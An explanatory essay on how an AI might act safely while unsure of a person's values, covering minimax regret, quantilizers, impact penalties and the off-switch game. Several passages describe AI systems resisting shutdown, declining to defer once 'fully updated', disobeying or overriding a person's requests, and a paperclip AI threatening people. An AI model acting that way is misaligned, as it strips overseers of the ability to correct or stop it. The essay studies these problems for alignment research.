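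Some people reflect badly even when nobody interferes. The breaker could describe Leo, who agrees with whoever spoke to him last, so his verdict depends entirely on who visits him on the final day. Or the breaker could choose Karl, who hates Steve as Fred does. Reflection removed the murder from Fred's volition, but Karl becomes more certain with every year of thought that Steve deserves to die. A builder who says that Karl's values are whatever he concludes has to accept that they include killing Steve. A builder who excludes Leo and Karl as unreasonable has narrowed the class of humans for whom the method must work, as builders did when they relied on assumptions about planners.

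Combining everyone's verdicts protects Steve from Karl, because other people would object, but the method of combining them can create new dangers. In a note added in 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding one. Suppose people negotiate over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the expected value of failing to agree is

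0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than a future worth nothing. The majority would therefore be better off giving the 1% all the resources in exchange for not creating a hell. Yudkowsky accepted that this rules out the random choice as a starting point for negotiation. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement the proposal.

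### Letting people do their own reflecting

An AI could avoid many of these problems by helping to keep people safe and free to argue, and letting them reach their own conclusions over years or generations, instead of predicting what they would conclude. Nobody would have to trust a model of Ruth in an imaginary room. People could change how they deliberate when they saw it going badly, and build new tools to help, including other kinds of AI. Christiano and colleagues consider this the best anyone can hope for. If our descendants can't work out what is good with all the help they will have, they argue, there is little reason to expect that a process we design now could do it.

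But actual reflection is also a process, with particular people present and arguments heard in a particular order. It happens only once, so if Ruth spends the month with the writers, she will never learn what she would have concluded by the sea. It also won't stop Leo from agreeing with his last visitor or Karl from hating Steve.

The AI would influence this process too, even if it tried not to. Ruth may need years to decide what her evenings are worth, and in the meantime the AI must either dim her phone when it lights up at eleven each night or leave it alone. She will be rested while she reflects if the AI dims it, and tired but with her evenings intact if it doesn't. She might reach a different conclusion in each case and be satisfied with it.

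## Can an AI act safely while human values remain partly unknown?

Ruth spends years deciding what her evenings are worth, but her AI has to do something about the phone every night. It could settle for actions that avoid disaster under every reward function that might be hers, rather than trying to find the right one and serve her values as well as possible.

The earlier example of the regret bound had three options and two candidate reward functions that were exact opposites. For Ruth, A could be locking the phone at eleven, B making the feed more entertaining, and C leaving everything as it is. C had the smallest worst-case regret, 1. That regret measures how much worse C is than the best the AI could have done, but C leaves Ruth no worse off than she is now.

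Now add action D, which floods her apartment.

| Action | Score if Ruth wants sleep | Score if Ruth loves her phone | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lock the phone | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B: make the feed more entertaining | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C: leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D: flood the apartment | −10 | −10 | 11 |

The candidates are no longer exact opposites, because they agree about D. An AI that can't tell which one is true can still avoid flooding Ruth's apartment without more evidence about her.

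However, we assumed that nobody like Ruth wants a flood. By Theorem 1, her behavior also fits a reward function that gives the flood 10 points. Without assumptions, every outcome ranks first under some candidate reward function, so no outcome ranks last under all of them.

Leaving things alone isn't automatically safe either. C is no worse than the status quo only because it is the status quo, which is a good reason to choose it only if the status quo is tolerable. For Vera, who hates everything she does, the status quo is about as bad as life can be.

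Still, these assumptions are much weaker than the ones we needed to identify Ruth's values. For example, people can agree that she wants a dry floor even if they disagree about whether she wants to sleep.

### Keeping the worst regret small

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a set of reward functions that might be the true one. They look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that set, a rule called *minimax regret* that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested but did not endorse:

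choose π′ to minimize max_R Reg(π′, R), for R in the set of candidates

If the smallest possible maximum is δ, then no other policy would have been better by more than δ, whichever candidate is true.

Under an older rule, maximin, the AI chooses the policy with the best worst-case score, which tends to make it more timid. Suppose the AI could dim Ruth's screen at eleven, which is worth 9 to her if she wants sleep and −1 if she loves her phone. Under maximin, the AI leaves the screen alone, because a worst case of 0 is better than −1. Under minimax regret, it dims the screen, because the largest possible regret is 1 if it does and 9 if it doesn't.

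To find the policy, Regan and Boutilier set up a game between two programs. One proposes a policy, and the other looks for the candidate reward function under which that policy does worst. The first then revises its policy, and they repeat this until the second can't find anything worse than the first has already allowed for. This can take a lot of computation. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) tries to get around a result that the general problem is intractable, and researchers are still working on methods that need less computation, as in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026).

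The AI can shrink δ by asking questions. Regan and Boutilier's program asks whether a particular reward is at least some number b, and a person can answer by choosing between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. The program focuses on questions that could reduce the maximum regret, and it often finds a nearly optimal policy while most of the reward function is still known only imprecisely.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set. If the set contains every possible reward function, the impossibility theorem applies, and δ is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. Ruth's answers can narrow the set only if we assume she answers in line with her values. Regan and Boutilier point out that observed behavior narrows it only if we assume the person acts optimally.

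### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues found that an AI that weighs all the evidence properly may still be unsafe without a special rule. They studied an agent that treats its reward signal purely as evidence about the true reward, in a world where only a few states give false readings. After exploring, the agent settles on whichever state looks best, but the same readings could also come from a world in which that state is one of the false ones. With 100 suspect states, the agent's long-run regret can be 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

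They improved on this with *quantilization*, which means choosing at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose a house has 10,000 states and at most 10 give false reward readings. The robot visits them all, picks one at random from those with a reading of at least 0.968, and stays there. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, so at least 316 states meet this threshold. At most 10 of those are false, so the robot has at least a 96.8% chance of a true reward of 0.968 or more. Its average reward is at least 0.938, and its regret is at most about 0.06.

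How the robot randomizes matters. If 99 doors lead to the faulty shower and one leads to a good kitchen, a robot that usually takes the best-looking door and sometimes tries one at random will nearly always end up in the shower. A quantilizer chooses among places instead of doors, so it has an even chance of reaching the kitchen.

The guarantee depends on the limit on false readings. To apply it to a person such as Ruth, we would have to assume that she acts against her values in only a small fraction of situations, and we could not establish that fraction by observing her.

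Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilizers while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relied on a different assumption. Her quantilizer starts with a *base distribution* of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks them by how well they seem to serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. It therefore never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, which limits its expected harm:

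expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base distribution

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as choosing from the base distribution, and no other strategy with the same limit does better. Suppose one in 100,000 of the suggestions Ruth's friends might make would be disastrous but score highest on the AI's measure. A maximizer would always choose it, while this quantilizer would choose it at most one time in 10,000.

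The forum essay *When to use quantilization* adds the condition that the part of the reward the AI can't see must only ever be harmful, and that people's usual actions must not do much hidden harm on average. Suppose instead that a tenth of the friends' suggestions do a hidden harm of 90 and the rest do a hidden good of 10, so the average is zero. If the harmful tenth scores best on the AI's measure, the quantilizer will pick a harmful suggestion every time. The essay concludes that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution guarantees a limit on losses. For Ruth, that means an AI that does what people already do, including their mistakes.

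*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. It also warns that narrowing the top fraction a quantilizer samples from will seem to improve results until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A distribution that treats all outcomes alike won't do, because *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that most goals favor keeping more options open, even for quantilizers that use such a distribution. Keeping options open can include avoiding shutdown.

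Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a 10% quantilizer acts on ten nights in a row, a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by treating the hidden harm as an unknown penalty at each step.

### Penalizing large changes

An AI could also stay near the status quo by paying a price for changing it. The thesis on power-seeking develops such a method, called attainable utility preservation. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and subtract a penalty from the AI's reward for taking action a in state s:

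penalty = λ · average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

Here Q_i is how well the AI could still achieve auxiliary goal i afterwards, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the AI smashes a vase, it can no longer achieve any goal that involves the vase, so it is penalized. In large simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, an agent with just one random auxiliary goal completed its task and avoided many side effects.

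The designers don't need to know what anyone values to use this penalty, but it tracks the AI's abilities, not Ruth's. An AI that locks her phone can still unlock it, so it would incur very little penalty. If the penalty tracked Ruth's abilities instead, it would discourage the AI from removing any of her options, even when she wants one removed, as she might when she uses an app that locks her phone at eleven.

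In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the goal a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, but only for the surroundings the designer had in mind. In new surroundings, the AI plans cautiously. If the designer of a delivery robot thought only about grass and dirt, the robot should go around lava, because the written goal doesn't show how bad crossing lava would be. This approach assumes that the written goal worked well in the original surroundings.

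### Learning from objections

An AI that serves the same person for years can learn from her complaints. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models an AI that faces a series of tasks and proposes a policy for each. If a proposal falls short of the person's best policy by more than ε, she objects and demonstrates what she would have done.

The AI keeps a region of reward functions that might be hers and acts on the one at its center. Each objection shows that the center is wrong in a particular direction, so the AI discards everything on that side. The region then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion. Since no objection ever removes the reward functions closest to the true one, the shrinking has to stop. If d numbers describe the person's reward, the AI makes at most

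2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however awkward the tasks are. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. The AI may never identify the whole reward function, but it stops making mistakes that matter. The bound isn't far from the best possible, since some sequences of tasks force any method to make a number of mistakes proportional to d · log(1/ε).

The proof assumes that the person notices every serious shortfall and demonstrates the best alternative. If the AI locks the phone at eleven, Ruth will object and demonstrate scrolling. If it leaves the phone alone, she will scroll and raise no objection at the time. Either way, the AI will infer that she values scrolling. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall the person fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is a normative assumption, and it would make most of Ruth's late nights acceptable.

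The theorem also limits the number of mistakes, not the damage each one does. Flooding the apartment counts as one mistake, so the AI would have to know about floods beforehand to avoid causing one.

### Asking before acting

An AI that is unsure what people value could wait for permission before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI has reason to do so. In its model, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever the person wants but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

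Suppose locking the phone tonight is worth 10 to Ruth if she wants sleep and −8 if she loves her phone, leaving it unlocked is worth 0, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants sleep. Locking the phone without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the AI asks first, and Ruth always answers in line with her values, it locks the phone only when she wants sleep, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than acting alone, and it is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad for her.

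But the advantage shrinks when the person makes mistakes or the AI becomes more certain:

| Chance that Ruth wants sleep, according to the AI | Lock without asking | Ask, if she always answers correctly | Ask, if she is right 80% of the time | Ask, if she is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

An AI that is 95% sure should ask only if Ruth answers correctly at least 96% of the time. An AI that is certain of a person's preferences has reason to wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. Sometimes we want an AI to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

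For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² · (how much more often she allows an action as its value rises) − |μ| · (chance that she overrules the robot's guess)

If an AI believed that Ruth, like Vera, always acts against her values, the first term would be negative and the AI would never wait for her decision. So we can't rely on an AI to accept correction if it might believe that everyone is like Vera, and ruling out that possibility requires a normative assumption.

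Designers can't fix this by making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations, the extra uncertainty made the robot wait more often but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. They proved that if she sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with the right model of her does better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this advantage is in the long run, but the more slowly the robot learns from her orders.

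A robot with the wrong model of a person's values can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose Ruth's AI assumes she cares only about sleep and entertainment. One night she asks for the phone because a friend is in trouble. The AI refuses because no weighting of sleep and entertainment would justify the call. In simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes would have done better by obeying. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed too often but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

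Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey for a trial period and check whether the orders make sense under its model. If too many don't, the robot should conclude that its model is missing something and keep obeying. Their analysis assumes noisy rationality, so the check won't reveal that Ruth gives the same bad order every night. They advise preferring obedience until the models improve.

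An AI can also choose when to ask. Everitt and colleagues proved that an AI can learn the true rewards by majority vote if it gets evidence about each state from more than 2q situations and at most q situations distort the evidence. If only one of Ruth's moods gives misleading answers, asking her in three different moods, such as at noon, at breakfast and in bed, would be enough. But someone has to assume that only one mood is misleading. Without that limit, the AI couldn't tell honest answers from answers that are all wrong in the same way.

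Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that *assistance games*, models in which an AI serves a person whose goal it can't see, are mainly a tool for analysis. He thought building current systems as solutions to such games wouldn't by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because those systems couldn't track uncertainty about goals well enough.

Later work has made the games larger and more realistic. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs they had in mind, and the assistant reduced the number of actions people needed. People pursue the goal of building a house competently, but Ruth may not pursue sleep competently. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the person knows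 everything the AI knows. Then, even if the person is perfectly rational, the best strategy for the pair sometimes has the AI avoid being switched off. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can make the AI defer less.

### When doubt gives no reason to ask

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn from the person's decision. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has this reason to wait, even if it is still unsure what they want. MIRI researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

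The AI in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is in this position from the start, since it already has Ruth's whole policy. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants sleep, and it knows that she will refuse if it offers to lock the phone tonight. She would refuse under both accounts, so hearing it doesn't change the AI's estimate. The AI expects 0 points for her if it waits for her answer, because the phone stays unlocked, and 2.8 if it locks the phone without asking. It therefore has no reason to listen to her, even though it thinks there is a 40% chance that it is wrong about what she wants.

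Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe another form of the same effect. If the robot treats the person's decision as a random event unrelated to the action's value, waiting for that decision never beats the better of acting and switching off. This includes the case where the robot can predict the decision perfectly.

The AI may also have reason to resist being switched off earlier, while it is still learning, if it expects to eventually do better than people can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute with the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI is unsure about the color and may ask us, but no answer will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

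Defenders of the approach reply that the fault is in the AI's initial assumptions. If those assumptions allowed for the right values and the evidence favored them, an AI that had learned everything it could would do what people want, and nobody would need to switch it off. This is a fair reply where evidence can settle what people value. In Ruth's case it can't, so what the AI does after learning everything it can depends on the odds its designers initially gave to each possible set of values.

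A fully updated AI can still avoid disasters. If both remaining candidates give the flood −10, an AI that maximizes their average will avoid it without asking anyone. The danger comes from harms that no candidate penalizes.

### Leaving people in control

Christiano's narrower aim of avoiding egregious misalignment doesn't depend on getting those odds right. An AI that meets this aim should not deceive people or resist their corrections, whether or not it knows what they want. In the example, it would not lock the phone when Ruth refuses, even though it expects that locking it would make her better off.

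This can go well only if people with such AI do not lose control of the future to less scrupulous systems. In *My research methodology*, Christiano therefore also rejects an algorithm if he can tell a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive. He wrote that it matters a great deal whether safety makes an AI 1.01 or 101 times as expensive.

Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, set out in a 2019 essay, is a reason to hope that people can keep up with AIs that don't share their values. Imagine 100 groups that each have 1% of the world's influence, one of them an AI that wants only paperclips. If some strategy would raise the AI's share to 20%, the other 99 groups could use it too. If all 100 do, their prospects are equal, so each can expect to keep 1%. People would have 99% of the influence and could decide later what to do with it. They wouldn't need to know their values yet,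 because money, knowledge and security are useful for almost any goal.

The argument works only if people can copy the AI's strategy. A paperclip AI could poison the air or threaten to, and people can't do the same because they need to breathe. It could also try to talk people out of their goals, while its own goal might be harder to change. People also have to spend some of their resources on staying alive and reasonably happy. Each group also needs an AI that gathers influence on its behalf and reliably hands that influence over, which is the problem Christiano set out to solve.

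Keeping people in control also requires some normative assumptions. If Ruth asks at noon for a lock and demands at midnight that the AI remove it, the AI has to decide which request has authority. It also has to know when persuasion becomes manipulation, since a feed can keep her up until one in the morning without ever overruling her. But these assumptions concern how people make and revoke decisions, so two designers could agree on them and still disagree about whether Ruth should sleep.

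### Which mistake is worse?

If the AI takes only actions that are acceptable under every remaining candidate set of values, it will never dim Ruth's screen, because dimming is unacceptable under one of them. This caution leaves Ruth and people like her losing sleep, and it makes the AI less useful with each candidate its designers add. People may then switch to an assistant that guesses what they value.

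An AI that does guess can be wrong in two ways. It can treat something a person values as a mistake, as it would by locking Nora's phone, or treat a mistake as something the person values, as it would by taking Ruth's scrolling for love. In the small model, each error loses one point a night, but in practice the harm depends on how forcefully the AI acts on its guess.

| The AI's error | It acts mildly | It acts forcefully |
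|---|---|---|
| Takes a value for a mistake | Dims Nora's screen, and she turns it up again | Locks Nora's phone for good and ignores her complaints |
| Takes a mistake for a value | Leaves Ruth's phone alone, and she is as tired as before | Fills Ruth's feed with whatever keeps her awake |

I think treating a value as a mistake is usually worse than the reverse, because it is harder to correct. An AI that has decided someone's choices are mistakes can dismiss her objections as more mistakes. If it instead treats a mistake as a value, she can still change her mind and tell it so. This argument is weaker when the AI acts forcefully. For example, a feed designed around Ruth's weakness makes it harder for her to change her mind.

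We can express the judgment as a threshold. Let p be the probability that the behavior is a mistake, L_o the loss from overriding a real value, and L_m the loss from leaving a real mistake alone. Overriding has the lower expected loss when

p > L_o / (L_o + L_m)

If letting a mistake happen and overriding a real value are equally bad, the AI should step in when a mistake is more likely than not. If overriding a real value is four times as bad as letting a mistake happen, the AI should step in only when the probability of a mistake is above 80%. When Ruth reaches in the dark for a bottle of drain cleaner instead of her cough syrup, the loss from letting the mistake happen, L_m, is enormous, and stopping her hand for a moment does almost no harm. The AI should therefore stop her even if it is far from sure that she is making a mistake.

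The AI can't infer any of these three numbers from Ruth's behavior without making assumptions about her. Ruth can tell the AI which mistake she would mind more, and it would be sensible to listen, but Nora would give the same answer.
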